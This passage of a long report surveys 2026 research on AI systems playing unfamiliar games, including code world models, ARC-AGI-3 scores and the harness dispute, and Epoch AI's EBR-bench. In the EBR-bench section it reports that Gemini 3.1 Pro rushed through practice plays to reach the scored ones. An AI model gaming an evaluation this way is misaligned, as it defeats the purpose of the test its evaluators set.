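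Quadranto, a game they invented, is a simple example. Two players move around a 4-by-4 grid, and whoever lands on the other wins. Each player knows their own square but only which quarter of the grid the opponent is in. At the start the opponent could be on any of four squares, so the function picks one of them, and the search looks for a move that works well on average over many such guesses.

Software can test a guess without knowing what really happened, by replaying the guessed history in the program and checking that the player would have seen exactly what they saw. This shows that the guess is possible, but not that it is likely. For example, a poker opponent who keeps raising probably has a good card, but a function that guesses a bad one still passes the test.

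The researchers tried two versions of the training records. In the "open deck" version, the records reveal the hidden cards and positions after the game. In the "closed deck" version, they contain only what one player saw and did, which is all that someone learning at the table would have. With a closed deck, the system keeps only the tests it can run without hidden information, and adds a check that random games in the program finish without crashing. In a bargaining game, the share of guesses that passed on new games fell from 100% with an open deck to 67% with a closed one.

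### Ten games and their results

Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten games, four of which they describe as new. The four are Quadranto, the 5-by-5 chess variant, a 6-by-6 tic-tac-toe that requires four in a row, and Hand of War, a card game in which the higher card takes both. However, the tic-tac-toe game is familiar, and Hand of War is a variation on the children's game War.

The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves, with the same rules and the same five records. The second was tree search with the game's true code, which shows how much a faulty program costs. This table adds up the results from both seats, 200 games per pairing, with open-deck records where they apply:

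| Game | Won–lost–drawn against Gemini | Wins by Gemini's forfeit | Won–lost–drawn against search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |
| 6-by-6 tic-tac-toe | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| 5-by-5 chess | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |
| Quadranto | 166–26–8 | 16 | 17–10–173 |
| Hand of War | 68–118–14 | 16 | 51–133–16 |

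The other three games are scored by payoffs instead of wins. The system earned about twice as much as Gemini at bargaining and did roughly as well or better at Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. At gin rummy, Gemini forfeited all but one of 200 games. Lehrach and colleagues report that their system beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games.

A player forfeited if it crashed or tried an illegal move, and the harness did not list the legal moves. Gemini lost every game of backgammon and almost every game of 5-by-5 chess this way, so those results measure rule following and give almost no evidence of which player would have played better. With a list of legal moves, as in the test by Verma and colleagues, Gemini would at least have finished its games. The best evidence that its opponent played better comes from Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe, where Gemini played legally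 and still lost.

Against an opponent that used the true rules, the system did about as well or better in five of the seven games, which is mostly reassuring. It did better in 6-by-6 tic-tac-toe, probably because Gemini had also written it a function that estimates who is ahead, which the opponent lacked. Backgammon is a puzzling exception. The detailed results show that the system lost 185 of 200 games, yet the researchers write that neither player was clearly better in any of the games without hidden information. They don't explain this. Perhaps the program's few errors involve especially important situations.

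In Hand of War, the system lost even to the random player, 119 games to 66. A version that guessed the current position directly, without first guessing the history, beat the random player 122 to 52. Both versions used the same rules and search, which suggests that the guessing function was the weak part.

No people took part, so these results don't show whether the system plays as well as a casual human.

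### A search algorithm for unfamiliar games

Once a program for the game exists, playing strength depends on the search. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model improve the search. In their system at Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly edits the code that decides which moves to explore and how to combine the results. Other copies of the model write functions for each game that suggest promising moves or estimate who is ahead. The search code has to do well across 50 training games, so an edit that helps with only one of them is unlikely to be kept.

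They compared the results of five separate runs with 15 established search algorithms, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. This table gives the share of games in which the new algorithms ranked above two of the established ones:

| Test games | Number | Ranked above basic tree search | Ranked above the search used in AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 61.5% | 65.2% |
| Held-out games | 19 | 59.7% | 62.2% |
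| Games generated from written rules | 360 | 59.1% | 70.4% |
| Games with trained neural networks as advisers | 17 | 54.2% | 52.9% |

The algorithms were developed without the held-out games, which include Amazons, Hanabi and Twixt. The advantage was about as large on these games as on the training games, but it is modest and nearly disappears when a neural network supplies the advice.

For the 360 generated games, a language model turned rules in ordinary English into programs, as in the earlier study. This shows that the translation now works on a large scale, but not how often it is correct. The algorithms compete on the generated program, so if the model misread a rule, they all play by the misread rule and none is at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues also selected the games carefully, so the 360 games can't be used to estimate what share of rulebooks would work.

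Li and colleagues also tested the new search against programs built for ten individual games. These programs won nearly every game at medium and high settings. Against their lowest settings, the new search scored between 32% and 41% at Othello, at most 10% at Go on a small board, and at most 7% at chess. They conclude that search improves on existing knowledge of a game but can't make up for missing knowledge. The tests didn't include ordinary people, who would also lose to a specialized chess program.

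### Learning from another player's advice

People often learn a game from a friend's tips as well as from the rules. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) modeled this kind of learning with ten small video games in which colored squares move around a grid. Players have to discover the rules by playing, sometimes with a short message from someone who has already played.

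The model keeps 20 candidate versions of the rules, each written as a program that it can run. It judges a candidate $T$ by the formula

$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T) \times P(L \mid T) \times P(T)$$

Here $P(T)$ favors simple rules. $P(E \mid T)$ measures how well the candidate predicts what has happened in the game so far, which the model estimates by replaying its own moves in the program. The language model Llama 3.1 70B supplies $P(L \mid T)$, the probability that somebody who believed these rules would write the message the player received.

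For example, suppose that two candidates are equally plausible and differ only in whether yellow squares kill the player. The message reads "avoid yellow". If Llama assigns this message 20 times the probability when the sender believes that yellow kills as when the sender believes it doesn't, the probability of the candidate in which yellow kills rises from 50% to 20/21, or about 95%. If the player later touches a yellow square and survives, the experience term lowers that probability. The player can therefore correct for bad advice, provided that they still try what it warned against.

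The human baseline is better than in most of these studies. 120 people each played five of the games, with up to 15 lives to finish four levels. A third got no advice, a third got advice from a person, and a third got advice from the model. Without advice, the model learned about as efficiently as people did, and advice improved its performance by 40%. In conference slides, Colas and colleagues report that the model could solve the games in fewer than ten lives. A version of Llama that reasoned and took notes before each move failed, as did a standard reinforcement learner.

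Most of the messages were helpful, and 64% explained how to win, but 11% contained errors. Players who had read about a danger ran into it less often. Human advice, which included remarks such as "the orange is like terminator", helped the model less than advice written by other copies of itself.

The model had one large advantage over the people, because its candidate rules were written in the same formal language that the researchers used to create the games. The true rules were therefore always among the possibilities, although the search was still difficult because five kinds of object allow more than 10²⁰ possibilities. It is an open question whether the model would succeed with a game written in some other way.

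### Whether the system has learned the game

Carlini's definition of an AI system includes programs that the system writes and runs, so a player like the one Lehrach and colleagues built qualifies under his conditions. People can still disagree about whether it has learned the game in any interesting sense.

One argument that the language model has learned the game is that the search algorithm contains nothing about any particular game, so all the system's information about 5-by-5 chess comes from the model's reading of the rules and records. When Aguilar Martín supplied only the records, none of five attempts at 5-by-5 chess produced a program that passed the tests. With the rules as well, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in four of five. We also don't usually discount help from tools when people use them, and would say that someone who tries out a plan on a spare board is still playing the game.

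The opposing argument is that the skill comes from the search. Replacing Gemini's program with a hand-written one made almost no difference at Connect Four, and tree search could already play well from hand-written rules in 2007. Gemini did most of its work before the first move. When Gemini had to choose its own moves at Connect Four, it lost all 200 games. If it had learned how to play from the rules, it should have won some.

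Each argument is partly right. The whole system can play a new game from its rules and a few records, but the language model inside it can't play that game well on its own. Which of these facts matters depends on what the forecast is for. Carlini asked about board games because he wanted to know whether a model could handle a new kind of problem from a description alone. The results support this for problems that have complete rules, a list of possible actions, and outcomes that take little compute to simulate. They are much weaker evidence about problems without these features, where the model would have to rely on its own judgment, which was poor at Connect Four.

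The division of labor between the language model and the search also changes with the game. In tests by Lehrach and colleagues, the functions that Gemini wrote to estimate who is ahead helped in only two of ten games and made no noticeable difference in the others. When Li and colleagues played against specialized programs, such functions limited how well the search could play. In those matches the language model contributes strategy as well as rules, so crediting the search with all the skill is less accurate.

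A system can also practice inside the program it writes. Lehrach and colleagues trained neural networks for 10 million steps inside Gemini's programs, without any further contact with the real games. These networks were weaker than tree search in most of the games without hidden information. A forecaster who rules out practice still has to decide whether training in a simulation built from the rulebook counts as practice or as thinking ahead.

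### Long rulebooks, open-ended games and other people

Gemini 2.5 Pro could not translate gin rummy accurately. The end of a round involves several steps: one player declares groups of cards, the other adds cards to them, and both count what is left, with bonuses for special cases. After all 500 calls, the programs were right on only about three quarters of the test moves. (The paper's text gives a slightly higher figure than its table.) Against an opponent that searched using the true rules, the system forfeited 94% of its games. Many family games have rulebooks at least this intricate, and a program that gets one scoring step wrong may lead the search to aim for the wrong result. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, so a newer one might well manage gin rummy.

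Open-ended games are difficult for a different reason. Tree search needs a list of legal moves, and a game in which players may describe any action has no such list, however well the model has learned the rules. Lehrach and colleagues leave games with free-form text or images to future work.

In their bargaining game, players divide a few items by exchanging numerical offers. They can't talk, and each player has 121 possible actions in all. The rules text Gemini received is a general guide to haggling, with advice such as staying polite and being ready to walk away. It doesn't describe the items, the offers or the scoring. Gemini still wrote programs that were right on 98% of test moves, so it must have worked out the game from the recorded play or remembered its code, which is public. This result therefore isn't evidence that a model can learn a negotiation game by reading its rules.

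Modeling other people can backfire even without conversation. Li and colleagues let their system use an opponent's actions to guess the hidden cards in Leduc poker. Its expected loss against an opponent with a perfect counter-strategy rose from 0.91 to 1.21, because such an opponent can bluff to mislead it. The problem is larger in a family game of Monopoly, where a player who proposes a trade has to judge what the others will accept and how they will react to a bad offer. A program written from the rulebook alone will lack this information because the rulebook doesn't include it.

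## 2026: games without instructions and the dispute over scores

The systems in the previous section started from written rules. Many video games come with almost no written rules, so players learn what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. At the start of 2026, there was good evidence that language models were bad at this. By September, one model had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on a test designed to measure this ability, depending on the software used with the model.

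### Why skeptics expected failure

Julian Togelius, a computer science professor at New York University, and his colleagues wrote that a language model playing a game it has not seen faces "almost certain failure". Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the passage from their paper. *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, from NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, summarizes their argument that each of the main methods that have worked in games lacks something a new game requires.

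Reinforcement learning needs far too much practice, often millions or billions of simulated plays. It also produces players that fit the exact situations they trained on, so shifting colors or positions can make them useless. Popular Science reports that one learner may need 4 million keyboard actions to finish a game, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while people usually figure out even unfamiliar mechanics in under 10 hours. The hours understate the gap in experience, because the learner acts about 30 times per second. A person who pressed three keys per second for 10 hours would make only 108,000 key presses.

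The general game players planned by search, which needs no practice at the particular game. However, search has to try out moves in a fast and accurate simulation, and most modern video games don't provide one.

Language models are trained on text, not on sequences of game positions and actions. According to Togelius and his colleagues, they also have no mechanism for building up and refining knowledge over long periods of play. When they do well at a famous game, they usually depend on a harness made for that game, and their performance drops sharply without it.

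These weaknesses are hard to fix one at a time. More reinforcement learning mostly improves play at the games in the training set, and a model that can write a simulator must still discover the rules first. People can start from years of experience with objects and intentions, and designers build games around what people find intuitive. Togelius and his colleagues therefore think a solution may require new architectures and new ways of learning.

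They have to explain why the same models are so good at programming, and they answer that programming resembles a game with clear rules, definite goals and immediate feedback, and that developers have trained models on it very heavily. Sam Earle, who also works on game-playing agents at New York University, doubts training on static data for a related reason. In *Research Statement*, Earle suspects that a model without enough grounding in interactive environments cannot have a true model of the world.

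Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which an AI must play and win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store without having trained on any of them. It gets about as much playing time as a person would need, perhaps tens of hours per game. They write that researchers are "nowhere near solving" this challenge and are not seriously attempting it. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* had already argued in 2016 that an AI able to play almost any video game, and to create a wide variety of them, would be intelligent by any reasonable standard. It predicted that the next advances in playing would come from combining neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and Monte Carlo tree search, and did not include language models.

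### The evidence they had

Togelius co-wrote the arcade-game tests by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini won about 10% of its attempts. In *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, an NYU Tandon interview about adapting a game benchmark to language models, he said of the models, "They absolutely suck. All of them." He was probably referring to their results in these tests. His description is more accurate for GPT-4o-mini than for newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which won most of its attempts at several of the same games.

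A text adventure can help test the claim that models struggle with these games because they were trained on text. In Zork, released in 1977, the player types short commands and reads what happens. *Playing With AI* (2026) reports that models completed about 10% of the game on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, about 20%. Turning on the models' reasoning modes did not help. The models kept repeating actions that had already failed and did not learn from their mistakes over several sessions.

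Zork consists entirely of text, and walkthroughs of it have been on the web for decades, so it should suit a language model much better than a new video game would. The models' failure at Zork is therefore hard to explain by saying that text and game positions are different kinds of data. It fits well with the other explanation, that the models could not accumulate knowledge as they played.

Popular Science also mentions some contrary evidence. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, plays three-dimensional games, including some it was not trained on. DeepMind calls it a significant step forward, but Togelius and his colleagues reply that such systems are still far from matching a human player.

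### A hundred games adapted from the app charts

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, came closer to the test Togelius proposes. They argue that the best measure of general intelligence is how well a system learns to play all the games people could design for one another, compared with people who get the same playing time. Their results, published in February, cover a small part of those games.

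They began with 7,500 games from the App Store and Steam and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which of them a person could reasonably play within a few minutes without special knowledge, such as the rules of poker. This left 100 games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each in JavaScript. People played each version and described what needed fixing until it worked. A game took about 30 minutes to produce. Other people rated the similarity between the copies' mechanics and the originals' at 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for unrelated games.

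For the human baseline, 106 people each played ten of the games for two minutes, so about ten people played each game. Seven models then played the same games. Because the models could not react in real time, the harness paused the game after every second and prompted the model for five lists of actions, one for each fifth of the next second. The prompt contained a description of the game, recent screenshots and the model's own notes. The models therefore did not have to discover everything about a game, but the description left many details of the mechanics for them to work out.

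The best model reached 8.5% of the human median. Six of the seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, scored too close together to rank. They also took at least 12 times as long as people to complete two minutes of play.

The models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games and mostly scored between 10% and 30% of the human level in the others, so the figure of 8.5% doesn't describe a typical game. Ying and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root, and they counted any score below 1 as 1. A model that scored 27 on 65 games and got the minimum on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of 8.5 and an ordinary average of about 18. If the minimum had been 0.1, its geometric mean would have been about 4. Any of these numbers would put the models far behind people, but the size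 of the gap depends on the averaging method.

The models did worst in games that demand memory, planning and learning how the game's world works, which agrees with what Togelius and his colleagues expected. Ying and colleagues consider slow reactions as a possible explanation for the models' poor results, but if these were the main problem, the models should have done worst in games that demand quick coordination. Two minutes leaves little time for learning, though, so the test can't show whether the models would have caught up over several hours.

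### A test with neither rules nor goal

In March, the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run AI benchmarks and competitions, released a stricter test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the test, describes 135 small turn-based games, which it calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Each game accepts some or all of five keys, an undo command, and a click on any cell. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and should win, and how to format a reply. They don't explain what any key does or what winning involves, so ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can discover rules rather than read them.

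In one environment, s5i5, clicking particular cells rotates, lengthens or shortens colored parts of a mechanism. The player has to find those cells, work out what each does, and guess from the layout what the finished arrangement should be. Each environment has several levels, of which the first is an easy introduction and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to avoid resemblance to existing games.

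Twenty-five of the environments are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition. The private environments are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so practicing on the public set should not help much.

The foundation paid members of the public to try candidate environments at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each one, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them independently finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments is based on this rule, and it doesn't mean that a typical person solves all of them. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

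### How the score works

Someone who tries every action in every position will eventually solve a simple game without understanding it. To reward understanding, ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes on a level with the number people took when they first saw it, and does not count reasoning between actions.

Let $h$ be the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and let $a$ be the number the AI took. The score for the level is

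$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. (The formula printed in the paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) A level that the AI doesn't finish scores zero.

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. An AI that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without the square, they would score 50% and 10%. The designers squared the ratio to distinguish more clearly between players who are nearly as efficient as people and players who are much less so. But ARC Prize planned to stop a model after five times the human number of actions, because long runs are expensive. The second AI would therefore be stopped at 50 actions and score nothing, and the lowest possible score for a completed level would be 4%.

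Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on those three levels, it scores 10%. The score for an environment can't exceed the total weight of the levels completed, and the final result is the average over all environments.

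A total score therefore combines how much a model completed with how efficiently it played. A score of 63% could come from a model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or from one that matched the baseline on the levels it finished but left many of the harder ones unfinished. A model can also score 100% for an environment while playing less efficiently than people on one level. If it gets the maximum of 115% on each of the first four levels, it can take about 20% more actions than people did on the last.

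### From 0.5% to 99.9%

These are the scores of commercial models on the semi-private set:

| 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 (beta) | Standard | 0.10% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
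| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's adapter | 99.9% |

The March scores are extremely low. A model could score roughly 0.5% by finishing only the introductory level, at human pace, in four of the 55 environments. The models apparently failed to get started in almost every game, which is close to the "almost certain failure" that Togelius and his colleagues described.

Scores rose unevenly among developers. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%, well below Claude Opus 5.

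ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the September tests, Astra with the adapter and the highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize also found that once the best models understood a game's mechanics, they usually completed it about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, it had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

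Astra kept notes in its own compact notation. For the game s5i5, it recorded each control's coordinates and operation, and it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colors. So although Astra had learned mostly from text, it could turn an unfamiliar game into something like text and reason about it in that form.

In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find paths. It then wrote programs to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and check those predictions against what happened on the screen. These programs are much like the code world models in the previous section, except that Astra had to find the rules itself. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no computer to help them.

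Astra was efficient in its use of actions, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per environment. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### What the adapter keeps between requests

The two September scores come from the same model playing the same games. A model such as Astra first writes reasoning that outsiders can't read, then a visible reply with its action and any notes.

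In the standard harness, the request for the next move includes the notes the model kept but not its hidden reasoning. The *provider adapter* uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long for the context window, the adapter uses *compaction*, which replaces earlier text with a summary.

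For example, suppose a door opens and the model considers three explanations. It rules out two of them in its hidden reasoning but writes in its notes only that the door is open. With the standard harness, it may have to consider all three again on the next turn, or it may settle on one it had already rejected. With the adapter, it can continue from its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's measurements are consistent with this. In the cases Astra solved with both harnesses, the runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took a little over a quarter of the time.

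The scores at each reasoning setting show how much the preserved reasoning matters:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The hidden-reasoning setting hardly matters with the adapter but matters a lot with the standard harness, where the model oddly did twice as well with no hidden reasoning as with a little. This is possibly because a model without hidden reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. A little hidden reasoning may replace this visible reasoning and then be lost.

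### Which harnesses give misleading scores

A harness can raise a score without making the model better at unfamiliar games. To show this, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on every public environment by replaying moves that people had made.

The foundation also reports results from a harness built at Duke University, which let a model run code to retrieve and analyze what had happened earlier in the game. *ARC-AGI-3* says that researchers developed such harnesses for three public environments and that the foundation then tried them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of the environment TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another environment, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

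The paper presents this contrast as clear evidence that success on familiar environments doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example supports this less directly than it seems, because TR87 is not among the three environments the paper names as the harness's targets. If the researchers had never seen TR87, the Duke harness carried over to one new environment and failed on another. Either way, the result shows that a high score on one game is a poor guide to performance on the next. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls, since the harness left the model unchanged.

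The provider adapter did not have this problem. It contains no strategy for ARC-AGI-3, and Astra averaged 99.9% with it over 55 environments that ARC Prize has not published. The average could not be that high if the adapter worked on only some kinds of game, as the Duke harness did.

A developer could still prepare a model for a secret test by generating millions of similar games and training on them, which ARC Prize calls domain-specific overfitting. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, with its two earlier benchmarks. In its reasoning on one of those tasks, Gemini 3 used the correct code for converting numbers into colors, although the prompt had not mentioned it. An outside tester can't easily rule out such training for ARC-AGI-3. Its private environments differ from the public ones to make such training less useful, but nobody outside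 OpenAI knows how similar Astra's training games were to the benchmark's.

### Three readings of the same result

OpenAI claims that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". In a footnote, it says that its harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. These settings are presumably the two features that ARC Prize describes.

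ARC Prize accepts both scores as measures of different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and says it can work out how a new environment behaves and achieve goals in it without instructions. But it does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, because the environments are small, predictable and closed-ended, unlike the real world. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed with the standard harness.

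ARC Prize has also changed its position. In an April paper, it wrote that the official leaderboard would not use a harness at all, but it now reports results with the adapter beside the standard ones. The paper gave a reason to expect this change when it predicted that the best general ideas from independent harnesses would end up in the companies' own products, as had already happened with step-by-step reasoning.

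Critics have focused on how OpenAI presented its scores. The Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an advance draft of the launch page gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the published page gave the higher figure, which Fortune prints as 99.99%. Several other scores on the page also changed, some more than once. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suggested that this could be "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get a better score. OpenAI answered that it always verifies results before publication and that changes from a draft are normal. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, but he wants companies to say what they changed.

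The late change in the ARC-AGI-3 score reflects a different reasoning setting and hardly matters. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, 98.6% at the maximum setting and 99.9% at the high setting, and OpenAI states that it reports the best result at any setting. Choosing the best of six makes the result look better, but with the adapter all six scores are within about three points of one another.

The choice of harness matters far more, because it changes Astra's score by 37 points. Under equal conditions, Astra scores 62.7%, about twice Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% next to that 30.2%, and the footnote about the harness refers only to Astra, so a reader could easily conclude that Astra is more than three times as good at these games. The table also doesn't show how Opus 5 would score with the memory features Anthropic built for it, and Astra's gain suggests that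 the difference could be large.

For a forecast about what an AI system can do, however, 99.9% is the more relevant number. People don't lose their train of thought after each move, and denying a model its earlier reasoning is an unusual handicap. Someone using Astra through its developer's software would normally have these features too. The standard score still shows a weakness in the model. When Astra had to decide what to write down, it often left out something it later needed.

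### Programs without network access

ARC Prize also runs a competition on the website Kaggle, where programs play hidden environments without a network connection and have nine hours to finish. They therefore can't call a model like Astra over the internet. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported an official score of 16.53% under these conditions. Because the competition limits what programs can use, a score this far below Astra's doesn't suggest that progress reversed.

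The same paper argues that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had concluded from the Duke experiment that perception did not limit the best models. Both claims can be right if the programs small enough for the competition have trouble recognizing objects in a grid of numbers and the largest models don't.

### What remains of the skeptics' forecast

The claim that a language model will almost certainly fail at an unseen game is no longer literally true. In September, a language model finished nearly everything in 55 games that were new to it, without instructions and in fewer actions than people needed. Even the 62.7% score from the standard harness is too high for failure to be almost certain. The claim fairly described the models of early 2026 but became outdated within months.

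The results also weaken the suggestion that language models would need a new architecture to accumulate knowledge. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. It may have changed the architecture as well, but that can't explain the rise from 62.7% to 99.9%, because both tests used the same model. Togelius and his colleagues were right that language models lacked a way to accumulate knowledge, but for games that take people a few minutes, keeping the earlier reasoning and summarizing it when necessary was enough.

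Their proposed test is much harder than ARC-AGI-3, and the rise provides little evidence about it. A popular commercial game can take tens of hours, so the harness would have to compress the record repeatedly and might lose details that seemed unimportant early on but matter later. Ten minutes of play in a small environment can't show how often this would happen.

The results also leave open the problem of games that don't wait for the player, which Manifold's traders had raised. ARC-AGI-3 allows unlimited thought between actions and doesn't count it, so its efficiency measure doesn't reward speed. The image is also simple, with 4,096 cells compared with about 2 million pixels on a high-definition screen.

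Commercial games also often have less definite goals. Popular Science gives the example of Red Dead Redemption, a western in which missions have clear endings but the player mostly lives the life of an outlaw, with no definite goal to infer. In ARC-AGI-3, an action always has the same effect in the same situation, so one careful experiment can establish a rule. In a game with random events or human opponents, the player may need many repetitions to learn a rule, and the opponents can change how they respond.

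Success at discovering rules also doesn't guarantee success at reading them. Long games that supply the full rules, such as the card games Earthborne Rangers and Slay the Spire, require players to interpret the text correctly and keep track of dozens of written exceptions. ARC-AGI-3 has no rulebook, so it doesn't test these skills.

Testing Astra on AI GameStore could supply the missing evidence. The benchmark has real-time games, a human baseline and a private set, and its published scores stop at GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If Astra still scored around 10%, the skeptics would be right about most video games and wrong only about slow, simple ones. If it scored close to the human median, the remaining disagreement would be about longer games.

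## July to December 2026: long games with the full rules supplied

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of small games that take people a few minutes. A long game with a printed rulebook instead requires the player to read the rules correctly, plan over several hours and remember what worked last time. EBR-bench, launched on 1 July 2026, tests these skills by giving models the rulebook of an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, and having them play it repeatedly. Epoch AI's launch report states the first result in its title, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). By October, some newer models were improving with practice.

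### How the test works

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, deals with its creatures and obstacles, and completes missions. Epoch AI chose it because it is too obscure for models to have learned much about it in training. It also consists almost entirely of cards with text, so poor image recognition can't be the main reason for a bad result. An experienced player needs two to four hours to play the part used in the test, and mastering the game can take dozens of plays.

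That part covers the first five days of game time in a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25. The score is the number of objectives achieved, out of 21. The test supplies all the rules but not the full list of objectives. According to the benchmark's main page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, these are a mix of completed missions, unlocked rewards and notable events that the model has to discover for itself.

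The prompt contains a shortened rulebook, and the model can also open the full rulebook and a glossary, look up any card, and view the map. A single play produces so much text that the harness has to compact it several times. For most models, it does so whenever the session reaches 250,000 tokens. Compaction can drop details, such as which deck earned which score, unless the model writes them in its notes, which survive compaction and carry over to the next play.

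### Fatigue and the choice of a deck

Much of the difficulty comes from a mechanic called fatigue. In many games, damage lowers a player's health. In Earthborne Rangers, it removes cards from the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards all at once. Epoch AI gives these figures:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
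|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

A deck has 24 cards. The last column fits the assumption that each round uses up one card plus the fatigue $f$, so that a day lasts $24/(1+f)$ rounds. For the expert, this is 24/1.6 = 15 rounds.

Suppose a hostile animal will cause one fatigue in each of the next five rounds. Driving it off takes effort now but saves five cards, enough for about three more rounds at the expert's rate. Experts deal with such threats before they pursue objectives. The models often pursued the objective first and accepted the fatigue, much as GPT-5.6 Sol filled the last empty screw hole in LongPuzzleBench.

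Players build their deck before the first day, and this choice matters more than any other. Epoch estimates that the strongest deck might achieve twice as much as the weakest. Each deck combines one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 broad types. A model with 24 practice plays could try most of them, but each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice plays, and some never tried another. Newer models did not try a wider range of decks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many as the more recent Opus 4.8.

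### July: thirty plays without improvement

For the launch report, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played 30 times in a row, knowing that only the last 20% of plays would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the expert level of 20 objectives. The newest models did better than those of a year before, but they were already better on the first play. Epoch AI guessed that a new player would achieve between 0 and 8 objectives at first, usually toward the lower end, so the models probably started ahead of many beginners.

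Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't use all of its practice. In plays 21 to 24, it ended each game as fast as it could to reach the plays that counted.

The July evidence was thin. Epoch had run each model only one to three times, which was enough to detect a climb toward 20 objectives but could easily have missed a gain of one. The expert level came from one experienced player's recollection of a recent game.

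Epoch also tested whether the models' notes were the problem by giving them better ones, in the form of a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, models achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch considered modest for something close to an answer key. Epoch later replaced it with a more detailed guide that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow, which raised scores by more. The models could therefore make better use of exact instructions than of general advice, which a player still has to apply to the current state of the game.

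### What Epoch inferred

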